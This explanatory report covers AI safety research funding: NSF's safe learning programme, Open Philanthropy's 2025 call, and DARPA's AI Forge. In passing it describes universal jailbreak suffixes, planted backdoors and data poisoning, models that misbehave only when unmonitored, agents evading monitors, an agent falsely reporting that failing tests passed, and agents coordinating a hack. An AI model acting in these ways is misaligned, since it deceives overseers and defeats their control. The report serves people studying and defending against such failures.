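Under **Components**, applicants describe the learned parts of the system and explain why they are appropriate. The drone team can describe a network that estimates the drone's position from camera images, and explain that nobody could write rules for this by hand. The chatbot is nearly all learned, so describing its components does little to narrow the problem.

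In the **Rationale**, applicants state in plain language what safety means for the whole system and why it is critical. The drone team might promise that the drone will always stay at least 20 cm from the walls and ceiling. The chatbot team would like to promise that the chatbot never gives harmful advice, but would then have to define harm. Because NSF accepted empirical definitions, the team could instead promise that doctors would rate fewer than one answer in 1,000 as harmful. That standard is usable, but it relies on the doctors to notice the harm.

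In the **Safety Plan**, applicants state their assumptions about the environment and describe a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how far the system has the safety property. Russell and colleagues' 2015 theorem, "if φ, then ψ", fits the proposal almost exactly, with the Rationale supplying the requirement ψ and the Safety Plan supplying the assumption φ. For the drone, φ might be that the lights are on and the air is still. The chatbot team must assume something about what people will type. Because NSF had excluded adversaries, the convenient assumption is that nobody will try to trick the chatbot, but this is false for any popular chatbot.

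**Validation** is a plan for testing all this through simulation, prototypes and real systems, which may be small-scale. This is easier for the chatbot team, which can put thousands of questions to a real model in an afternoon. The drone team needs a simulator and a few drones that it can risk crashing.

On balance, the form suits people who can write down both φ and ψ, which control theorists and verification researchers do as part of their work. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* confirms that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (using mathematical proof to check software and machines). A misalignment researcher would have had more trouble than either team, because the Rationale requires applicants to state the intended objective precisely enough to test it, and for a very capable system this is often the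 unsolved part of the problem.

### Who chose the projects

NSF managed the peer review and made every award decision. It said a programme officer would usually consult three to ten outside experts before advising the division head whether to fund a proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, and had access to the proposals, unsigned reviews and summaries of the panels' discussions. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF would share the annual and final project reports with both organisations.

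Open Philanthropy therefore had much less control than over its direct grants, for which it chose the researchers itself. It could influence the selection only beforehand, through the wording of the call. But the call offered four times as much money as Open Philanthropy had contributed, and gave it access to researchers at every US university, including many who had never thought of asking a philanthropist for money.

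NSF limited each person to one proposal per deadline and two awards over the life of the programme. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Synergy projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF planned to fund up to five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at each deadline. If all nine received the maximum, the total would be $10 million, which equals the annual budget.

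### What three million clean runs prove

NSF let applicants establish safety by mathematical proof or by experiment. The simplest experimental guarantee comes from running the system many times without a failure.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To get a 95% upper limit on p, set this chance to 5%:

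$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. So 10,000 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If each trial is a ten-minute drive, three million take 57 years of nonstop driving. A simulator running 1,000 drives at a time could finish in three weeks, but the limit would then apply to the failure rate in simulation. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

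The trials also have to be independent. Three million video frames from 1,000 drives count as far fewer than three million trials, because a car that handles one frame of a quiet street will probably handle the next.

The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not, and let W be the largest value of the weight w(x) from the earlier section on distribution shift, with test data in place of training data. Then

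$$p_{\text{use}}=\sum_x w(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,f(x)\ \le\ W\,p_{\text{failure in test}}$$

With the snow figures used there (1% of the test drives and half of the owner's), W is 50. The limit rises from one failure in a million drives to 50 in a million, which is the true rate if all the failures happen on snow. If the test included no snow, the car could crash on every snowy drive and still have a perfect test record.

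This arithmetic also gives a good reason for NSF's "appropriately pessimistic" test environments. Suppose the team puts snow in half of its three million test drives and sees no failures. For an owner who meets snow on only 1% of drives, the largest weight is 0.99 / 0.50, or about 2, so the limit doubles to two in a million, whereas it rose by a factor of 50 when the test conditions were too easy. This only helps with hazards the team thinks to test, such as snow. For hazards that nobody thinks of, NSF relied on monitoring.

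Testing is harder still for a system that keeps learning, because each update strictly produces a different system, and the three million trials were run on the old one. Researchers don't have to restart the count from zero if they can show that an update changes only certain behaviour, but showing this is itself a research problem.

Trials without failures are weakest as evidence about unintended objectives. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of a video game level, an agent that simply runs to the right will collect it three million times in a row. A model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught, like those built for the Poser benchmark, could pass any number of tests in which it can detect monitoring, then misbehave after release because the conditions have changed.

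Participants in the 2025 workshop described statistical methods as brittle under distribution shift and liable to miss rare events. Worst-case proofs avoid sampling, but they are hard to scale to large networks and also depend on assumptions about the environment. A well-known benchmark for these proofs consists of networks designed to prevent unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Some participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case would make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is likely to be hit from behind.

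### The awards

NSF (2023) announced the first 11 awards on 31 October 2023. They totalled $10.9 million, slightly more than the planned budget.

NSF gave the programme a slightly different emphasis in the announcement. It mentioned generative AI, a term missing from the February programme description, and promised systems "rigorously tested to ensure that unsafe behaviors will not arise when deployed". Testing cannot ensure that, and NSF had worded the call more carefully.

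The second deadline, in January 2024, led to at least three more awards. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes one at Georgia Tech that draws on control theory and formal methods. A second, at Purdue University, is about testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO. The third went to the University of Illinois, where Han Zhao and Tong Zhang received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products (Adams 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*).

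The table sorts these 14 projects by their main emphasis.

| Institutions | Round | System studied | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 1 | Self-driving cars and home robots | Control, verification and testing |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | 1 | Power systems | Control, verification and testing |
| Illinois, South Carolina | 1 | Autonomous systems | Control, verification and testing |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | 1 | Robots in unknown surroundings | Control, verification and testing |
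| Virginia | 1 | Self-driving cars | Control, verification and testing |
| Nebraska, Augusta | 1 | Autonomous systems, including vehicles | Control, verification and testing |
| Georgia Tech | 2 | Autonomous systems | Control, verification and testing |
| Purdue | 2 | Autonomous vehicles | Control, verification and testing |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 1 | Reinforcement learning systems in general | Reinforcement learning |
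| Pennsylvania | 1 | Robots | Reinforcement learning |
| Harvard | 1 | Generative AI such as ChatGPT | Language and other generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | 1 | AI that generates sequences, such as text | Language and other generative models |
| Illinois | 2 | Foundation models | Language and other generative models |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Machine learning models in general | Detecting unfamiliar data |

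Of the 14 projects, eight are mainly about control, verification and testing, three about language and other generative models, two about reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), and one about detecting unfamiliar data. None is mainly about interpretability. The first round accounts for 11 of the projects, with six on control, verification and testing, two on generative models, two on reinforcement learning and one on detecting unfamiliar data. At least seven of those 11 are about physical machines.

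Some of these placements are debatable, because NSF's public summaries of the first-round projects are only a sentence or two long. The Virginia project uses reinforcement learning to find its traffic scenarios, so it could go under reinforcement learning instead. The UCLA and Illinois project verifies language models, so it could go in the first category.

Misalignment barely features in the funded projects. The Harvard project, whose title refers to generative AI safety in the "Near and Long Term", aims at theoretical assurance that AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. UCLA and Illinois list alignment with human values among several benefits of their work. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so nobody outside NSF and its partners can tell whether few people applied to study misalignment or many applied and were rejected.

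Applicants took up NSF's vocabulary. The Georgia Tech abstract repeats, almost word for word, the call's sentence about the limited assurance that a fixed test set provides, but changes "high-stakes" to "complex". The project's leader, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, already specialised in control theory, reinforcement learning and assured autonomy. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports that he received $400,000. The award did not take him far from his field, though the borrowed sentence does not prove that he would have done the same research without the call.

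The Nebraska and Augusta project is an example of work that closely fits the compulsory sections. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes methods that give both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety, for hazards such as collisions with cyclists. A grant record on GrantEngine, a site that collects funding notices, appears to be for the same project and describes validation on F1Tenth, a test system of small self-driving cars, which is the kind of small-scale trial NSF had in mind.

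### How three of the projects approach safety

The Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project deals with tail risk. In *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning tracks only the average reward, which is too little information for safe decisions. They propose estimating the whole distribution of rewards instead.

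Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The first earns 9 points every time. The second earns 10 points in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run the robot falls down some stairs and loses 80. The second route has the higher average, (99 × 10 − 80) / 100 = 9.1, so an ordinary learner chooses it. The average of the worst 5% of runs, a conditional value at risk like the one in the GARD-funded paper, is still 9 for the first route but (4 × 10 − 80) / 5 = −8 for the second. A robot that has the whole distribution of scores for each route can compare them by this measure or any other.

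The robot has to learn the distribution first. By the same reasoning as for the 3/n rule, it needs about 300 runs on the second route to have a 95% chance of discovering the stairs, which it does only by falling down them. Ying and colleagues therefore treat safety during exploration as a separate problem from the safety of the finished policy. Rarer accidents are even harder to learn about, because an estimate from experience doesn't include accidents that have never happened.

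Researchers on the Illinois and South Carolina project accept that the learned component may fail and plan for a handover. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes an architecture in which control passes between high-performance learned components and high-assurance alternatives. The idea comes from an older design called Simplex, in which a sophisticated controller flies the aircraft while a simple one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, stands by. The simple controller takes over if the aircraft approaches the edge of the region in which that controller can still recover it.

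This design is more relevant to misalignment than most of the programme's work, because the monitor can step in regardless of why the learned controller is behaving badly. It would take control away at the same boundary whether the controller was competently pursuing the wrong goal or just making mistakes. But the design works only if engineers can define the dangerous region and detect its boundary in time. That is feasible for an aircraft's height and speed. Nobody knows how to define such a region for a language model that gives subtly bad advice, and there is no simple, trustworthy substitute that could take over the conversation.

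The University of Pennsylvania led two first-round projects. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) lists one of them, on "Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning", in the Synergy category. According to NSF's summary, the project is meant to produce a reinforcement learning framework with precise mathematical and empirical guarantees. "Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, a general method for using past errors to set a safety margin.

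Suppose researchers run a robot 99 times and record the error in its estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle. They sort the errors by size and find that the 95th smallest is 30 cm. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors, so there is at least a 95% chance that it will be no more than 30 cm. The robot can then keep an extra 30 cm away from everything. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the neural network works, which makes the method attractive for parts that nobody can analyse. Like the clean-run limit, it does depend on the conditions staying the same. A margin that held in all but one run in a million would need 999,999 recorded errors.

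### After the second round

The February 2025 workshop brought in expertise the programme mostly lacked, especially in language models and machine learning theory. One of its four working groups covered attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the call. Participants also counted resilience to adversaries as one of three broad kinds of safety, along with keeping a system in safe states and making it safe for the people who interact with it.

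Participants recommended more research on interpretability, on AI agents that use software tools, and on groups of models that work together. They criticised much existing robustness research as too narrow because it considers small changes to pixels, when practical problems more often come from rain, fog or physical changes that people make to the scene. In discussing safety for people, they said that a model which gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. By that standard, the CoinRun agent would have been unsafe even on the levels where it collected every coin, and would have remained so after three million successful runs.

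The workshop report argues that government should fund this research because safety is hard to turn into profit and so gets less priority in industry. The argument is plausible for general methods, which would help a company's competitors as much as the company itself, although companies have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing failures and many of the workshop's participants depended on government grants.

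NSF now lists the programme as archived. Its second and last deadline passed in January 2024, but several projects are still running. Arizona State University lists its $750,000 share of the first project described above, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, as active until September 2027, when the Georgia Tech and Purdue awards also end. If the other first-round projects also began in October 2023, those with three-year terms reached their planned end in September 2026.

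## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research

While NSF was funding research on cars and drones, Open Philanthropy was changing its idea of robustness. Its earlier grants had paid academics to make models resist attack. In early 2025 it issued a call that still favoured adversarial testing, but it wanted researchers to look for models that skilfully do what their developers have forbidden and had little interest in models that make mistakes. Two results from 2022 and 2023 help explain the change.

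### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, a safety research lab, to make a language model system almost perfectly reliable at one simple task. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One model proposed sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury.

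The team used adversarial training, in which contractors wrote sentences that described an injury but that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the team then trained the classifier on them. In most earlier research, the attacker could make only small changes to a picture, but these contractors could write whatever they liked. People had to check every example, because no formula could tell whether a sentence described an injury.

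Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without help, and from 13 to 26 with a software tool built by Redwood. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a random sample of 100,033 passages, 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier and the one without adversarial training each missed two of these.

The final classifier missed few injurious passages largely because it rejected anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which also removed about a quarter of the harmless passages. That left roughly 74,000 harmless passages and two injurious ones, or one failure in 37,000. At this rate, 100 million published sentences would include about 2,700 injurious ones. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two failures, and Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that random sampling is a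 very inefficient way to measure such a reliable system.

Redwood's researchers later admitted that their first announcement of the project had been too positive, and that they had fallen well short of their aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. One of them needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage with a gruesome death that the classifier let through. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack, much as the winner of the trojan challenge may have learned to recognise the organisers' method. They blamed some of the outcome on their own choices, such as updating the classifier too rarely, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training cannot work.

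Redwood's researchers also decided that they had chosen the wrong kind of task. The classifier could fail because it did not understand that a sentence described an injury. A bigger model would make fewer of these errors, but this would teach researchers little about whether a model was trying to do what people wanted. The team now wanted to study disasters that only a capable model could cause, such as a break-in at a data centre. A model able to plan the break-in would also be able to refrain from it.

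Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide to the call's research areas recommends Ziegler's argument that future projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence".

### Suffixes that undid safety training

The 2023 result concerned chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found that they could automatically generate suffixes, text added to the end of a request, that made a model much more likely to comply. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes the method as simple and effective. The researchers called these attacks universal, because one suffix worked on a wide range of requests, and transferable, because suffixes developed on some models also worked on others. One of the researchers was Zico Kolter, an Open Philanthropy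 robustness grantee.

The suffixes made adversarial robustness look more important because a chatbot that gives dangerous help is already a problem, whereas a misclassified cat photograph had mostly served as a warning about future systems. But Redwood's experience suggested that many failures under attack are not evidence about a model's goals, so a funder who cared about misalignment still had to choose which failures to fund research on.

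### What the call offered

Misalignment is the main concern of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Open Philanthropy feared that AI systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, as short as the Future of Life Institute's first-round proposals in 2015. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for access to commercial models, a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organisation. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to revise their ideas and for a few late entries (*Request for Proposals*, 2025).

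The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy starred the areas it most wanted to fund and put a dagger beside those where it would hold proposals to a high standard.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | One team tries to make a model obey a rule, and another tries to find exceptions |
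| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that fake good behaviour during training or trick the people who score them |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Predicting or changing a model's behaviour from its internal workings |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Theory, and estimates of very rare misbehaviour |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clearer thinking about risk, and new plans for superintelligence |
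| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** | |

Half of the starred areas are in the adversarial cluster: jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, control evaluations, backdoors, and alternatives to adversarial training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its developers' rules. So Open Philanthropy was still interested in worst-case testing, which it described as necessary to make catastrophic failure unlikely.

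Open Philanthropy also gave an argument that most of its earlier robustness grants had lacked. It described two situations that worried it: agents close to human ability doing much of the world's work, and AI far exceeding human ability, so that today's safety methods stop working. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these concerns. A researcher with a finished plan for image classifiers could have added a paragraph about superintelligence, but the proposal would still have had to meet the guide's criteria for its research area. The version of the guide that Open Philanthropy (2025) posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, contains about a hundred example projects.

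A reader of the forum announcement by Open Philanthropy (2025) asked how proposals tend to go wrong. The first failing listed in the reply was "Not reading the eligibility criteria".

### Competent violations

The most important criterion is in the research area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. Open Philanthropy wanted inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal, whether or not anyone has told it to, rather than inputs that make it hallucinate, misunderstand, make a mistake or get sidetracked while pursuing a harmless goal.

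Open Philanthropy admitted that there is no sharp line between competent and incompetent behavior. A model shows competence when its actions achieve some goal, or seem chosen to achieve it, over several steps or in several versions of the situation. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred research on agents, which take a series of actions instead of just answering a question. It compared its criterion to a measure from AgentDojo, one of the SafeBench prize winners. That benchmark credits an attacker when the agent carries out the attacker's plan, but not when the attack merely derails the agent.

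This is because Open Philanthropy expected failures caused by incompetence to "resolve over time" as developers made their models more capable. A more capable model will misread fewer documents even without philanthropic funding, but it will also be better at pursuing a forbidden goal if it has one.

Looking for competent violations partly fixes the weakest step in the earlier argument for robustness grants, the inference that a model that survives attack has learned the right goal. Researchers have to find situations in which the intended goal and the forbidden one lead to different actions. These situations are still hard to find, and a failed search may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong places.

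Open Philanthropy preferred work on behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid, since this shows how well they can instil a rule when they try. It also said it was more interested in safety, meaning violations that happen when nobody is trying to cause them, than in security, meaning violations that an adversary can cause. This preference reversed the emphasis of GARD and of Open Philanthropy's own earlier grants, although inputs that an attacker chose were still eligible.

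Researchers needed a way to tell natural inputs from attacks. Open Philanthropy suggested searching records of real use after removing adversarial inputs, or choosing text to which a language model assigns high probability. It also asked for work on better definitions.

### One model, without a guard

Proposals in the area on alternatives to adversarial training had to improve the worst behaviour of a single model instead. Adding a second model to screen requests or check answers did not count, because a monitor has faults of its own, and a human attacker or the monitored model itself might learn to evade it. The call preferred competent violations in this area but did not require them.

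This rule would have excluded Redwood's filter, because the model that wrote the stories never learned to avoid injuries. It would also have excluded Fuxin Li's detector for attacked images. However, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund monitoring under other parts of the call.

Adversarial training itself had become the method to replace. Open Philanthropy wrote that, when applied to language models, it "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". One of its suggested replacements, latent adversarial training, keeps the old formula but changes what the imaginary attacker may alter:

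$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, h(x)+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is the text a model receives and h(x) is the pattern of numbers that text produces inside the model. Training now searches for a change δ to those numbers that brings out bad behaviour, then teaches the model to behave well despite it. Nobody has to find the words that would cause the bad behaviour, which is a large advantage when there are too many possible texts to search.

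Researchers still have to choose S, and they have generally used a small region around internal patterns they have already seen. Open Philanthropy pointed out that an input that causes rare and terrible behaviour may produce a pattern well outside this region. But if researchers make the region much larger, it will include patterns that no real text could produce, and they will train the model against dangers that do not exist.

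### Old kinds of robustness in new uses

Open Philanthropy also found new uses for the other three kinds of robustness. It wanted researchers to test safety methods by planting backdoors in language models, then seeing whether the best available training could remove them or a monitor could catch them. Open Philanthropy assumed an attacker with full control of the model's weights. It gave lower priority to the two defensive tasks from the 2022 trojan challenge, telling backdoored models from clean ones and reconstructing triggers, because it thought they were too difficult under that assumption.

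Distribution shift reappeared as a possible trigger. Open Philanthropy was more interested in models that change their behaviour when the situation changes, for example when they read news more recent than anything in their training data, than in planted backdoors that might respond to a phrase. A model that reacts to a changed situation is closer to how a misaligned model might behave well in testing and badly afterwards.

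Tail risk became a starred area on estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy asked whether knowledge of a model's internal workings could be used to estimate this probability when it is too small to measure by sampling. Redwood had asked for better measurements of the same kind in 2022.

### Three cases

DARPA's altered stop sign, which a car misidentified as a speed limit sign, doesn't count under the 2025 criterion. The car is still following the road signs but has misread one, and the attacker's choice of sticker doesn't change that.

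A chatbot that someone tricks into giving forbidden help is a harder case. If the help is wrong or useless, the violation is not competent. Correct help is still borderline, because most jailbreak researchers only check whether a model complies, and Open Philanthropy asked for something stricter. An agent that carried out the forbidden task over many steps, and tried another approach when one failed, would clearly qualify, though it would still rank below a failure that nobody provoked.

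An agent that deceives its user without any prompting is closest to what Open Philanthropy wanted. But one false statement isn't enough to show deception. If a programming agent reports that all its tests passed when one failed, it may have lied, or it may have misread the results.

Open Philanthropy suggested changing parts of an input to see what triggers a model's apparent deception, and checking whether the model is only playing a role. In an experiment along these lines, a researcher could run an agent 200 times on tasks where a test always fails. In 100 runs, the researcher tells the agent that the job is complete only when every test passes. In the other 100, the researcher tells it that honestly reporting a failure also completes the job. If the agent reports falsely 30 times in the first group and twice in the second, the false reports seem to serve a purpose. If the counts are 30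 and 29, the agent is probably bad at reading test results.

### Incompetent systems can also kill people

The obvious objection is that a mistake can be as deadly as a deliberate act. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign can kill a pedestrian whether it misread the sign or meant to hit someone. Ziegler and colleagues defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure, whether or not the failure involved skill.

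The call's reasoning implies that mistakes will become rarer without special funding, not that they are harmless. Companies lose customers when their products make mistakes, so a philanthropist who pays to prevent ordinary errors may add little.

But a falling error rate does not guarantee falling harm. Let N be the number of times people use AI for dangerous work in a year, p the chance of a serious mistake each time and c the average harm a mistake does. The expected harm is

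$$H = N \times p \times c$$

If better models halve p but people trust them with eight times as much dangerous work, H quadruples. Mistakes "resolve" in the sense that matters only if p falls faster than N and c rise, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason to expect that.

The forecast is also less convincing for mistakes that an attacker looks for. Ziegler and colleagues thought larger models would do substantially better at their task but that the situation would remain "qualitatively the same", because even the best models failed to understand many things that people understand. The Inverse Scaling Prize had already found one such weakness, obeying embedded commands, that grew with model size.

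Some ordinary mistakes also let competent violations through. For example, an agent's plan can succeed because a monitor fails to understand what the agent is doing.

Still, events have supported Open Philanthropy's view that competent violations deserved attention. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days. Incompetent agents could not have done this. The criterion is a reasonable way to direct one funder's money towards a problem that gets worse as models improve, but as a definition of safety it would leave out most of the accidents that NSF wanted to prevent. Open Philanthropy did not present its list as a ranking by importance, and said it favoured areas its own evaluators knew.

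### What Open Philanthropy funded

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call "helped more than triple" the organization's spending on technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, averaging under $785,000 each, and was about 28 times the combined value of the 15 earlier grants for adversarial robustness.

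The $157 million covers the whole year's technical grants, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the call's share or a breakdown by research area. So it isn't possible to tell how much went to research on competent violations, or whether funding favored the starred research areas. One known recipient is Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, who won two grants through the call, according to a September 2025 university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

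Spending has kept growing. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical research, security and efforts to bring people into the field, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Two of its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, whose failed filter had helped inspire the competence criterion.

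Coefficient Giving has issued other calls since, but apparently no second call for technical safety research like the 2025 one. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February 2026. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call on global health and wellbeing as AI advances, which closed in August. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, so the funder is choosing founders more than research topics. A successor to the 2025 call may follow, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with the grantmaking team, says fellows might write part of "a future RFP".

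### Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute

Schmidt Sciences, which had paid for the SafeBench prizes, defined its 2026 call by type of system instead of type of failure. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sought technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Projects could last one to three years and receive up to $1 million in one tier, or from $1 million to more than $5 million in the other. The stated aim was trustworthy deployment, and a model can be untrustworthy because it deceives people or because it makes mistakes. On that description, a study of why a leading model misreads medical records would fit Schmidt's call but not Open Philanthropy's area on jailbreaks, and a study of a small network that reads road signs would fit neither.

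In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed other sources of funding for applicants, including the "systemic" safety grants from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The name suggests a concern with the institutions and services that rely on AI as well as with the model itself. From that point of view, one misread road sign matters less than the possibility of a million cars with the same software misreading the same sign on the same day. That problem has little to do with whether the software was competent, and making a single model more robust is only one possible remedy. A city could also keep some traffic lights that don't depend on the software, or require different cars to use different systems. The institute ran a separate bounty programme for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents, which is closer to Open Philanthropy's interest in what capable models do.

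## AI Forge: the 2026 call from DARPA and NSF

DARPA's GARD programme funded defences against attackers, while NSF's 2023 programme excluded them. In June 2026 the two agencies launched AI Forge, a joint programme in which robustness means resistance to attackers and misalignment comes under a different heading.

### One line in a White House plan

AI Forge began in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The White House chose these three subjects and left DARPA to decide what each would cover.

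At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each of three subjects, according to *AI Forge*, the report DARPA released that June. DARPA did not name the companies. Its list of participants includes no universities, although universities are to lead all the research.

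The interpretability challenges are to develop methods that show an operator why a model did what it did. The control challenges are to develop ways to specify what an AI system should do, keep it within limits, correct it while it runs, and gather evidence that it will behave as intended.

### Five challenges about attackers

DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary", which may itself be an AI. DARPA only briefly mentions subtle changes to data, the subject of much earlier research, and describes them as something attackers have moved beyond.

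"Resilience to Training Data Compromise" is about poisoned data and backdoors. DARPA thinks nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, and warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files can do the damage. Suppose 300 files are enough, however large the collection. An auditor who opens a million files at random from a collection of a billion has only a 26% chance of opening even one of the 300, and may not recognise it.

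DARPA therefore wants models that withstand some bad data, for example through a provable limit on how far any part of the data can influence the result. A simple way to get such a limit is to train 1,001 small models, give each file to only one of them, and let the models vote. If 900 would have given the right answer without poisoning, 300 poisoned files can corrupt at most 300 of them, so the right answer still wins by at least 600 to 401. But a large language model needs far more data than a thousandth of the collection, so this method doesn't solve DARPA's problem.

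"Defending Interactive AI from Adaptive Adversaries" concerns attackers who probe a system repeatedly and learn from its replies. DARPA expects some of them to use AI that can launch thousands of probes a second. If one probe in a million succeeds, a person making 100 a day would need about 27 years on average to succeed, but software making 1,000 a second would need about 17 minutes. Making the model ten times harder to fool would only increase the software's time to just under three hours. Cutting the attacker off after 10,000 probes, however, would leave it about a 1% chance of success, even with the original model.

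This arithmetic supports DARPA's request for defences that monitor the whole interaction and respond as it happens. The aim is to make attacks require more resources, a more realistic goal than GARD's final targets.

In "Active Defense Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems", an attacker has taken over some of the AI agents in a group, or some of their messages. The other agents must detect and isolate the compromised ones and still complete the group's main task. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem for decades. A standard result is that a group exchanging unsigned messages can reliably agree on a plan despite *f* compromised members only if it has more than 3*f* members, so ten agents can tolerate three. This result helps little if all ten are copies of one model, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. DARPA nevertheless sets the demanding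 goal of building groups that are "architecturally incapable" of causing a catastrophe at an attacker's prompting.

"Hardening Continual Learning Systems" covers models that keep learning while in use. DARPA has already decided that the military benefits of such models outweigh the risks, and it wants researchers to make them secure. An enemy might gradually feed a model false data. If an alarm sounds only when accuracy falls by a point in a day, an attacker who lowers it by a tenth of a point a day can take away ten points in 100 days without setting off the alarm. Comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy 100 days earlier would reveal the loss but not the cause, since the model's environment may also have changed. DARPA wants methods that distinguish harmless distribution shift from an attack, so researchers can't study one and ignore the other, as they often could under earlier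 calls.

The last challenge, "Credible Benchmarking for Adversarial Robustness", is to develop common measures of how well systems withstand attackers who adapt, and tests that turn red teams' findings into repeatable evaluations. The results should be credible enough for an official to rely on when certifying a system for use. DARPA gave GARD's teams numerical targets, but it has published none for AI Forge and asks the researchers to devise the measures. This is sensible given the trouble with GARD's formulas, but it means the first projects will start without an agreed measure of success.

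### Misalignment as a kind of unreliability

The AI Forge report hardly uses the word "safety", which was prominent in DARPA's publicity for GARD. DARPA writes instead about reliability, national security and mission assurance, which roughly means evidence that a system will do its job in an operation. Yet the control challenges mention goal misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent", terms that do not appear in the robustness challenges. Open Philanthropy once justified grants for adversarial robustness as a means to AI safety in general, whereas DARPA treats attackers and wrong goals as separate problems.

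Some evidence suggests that DARPA treats alignment as part of reliability. It describes goal misgeneralisation as a learned capability that works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Almost the opposite happened in CoinRun, where the agent kept its skills but had the wrong goal. By DARPA's definition, a car that cannot see in snow has a goal misgeneralisation problem, so a researcher could propose an ordinary project on distribution shift under that name.

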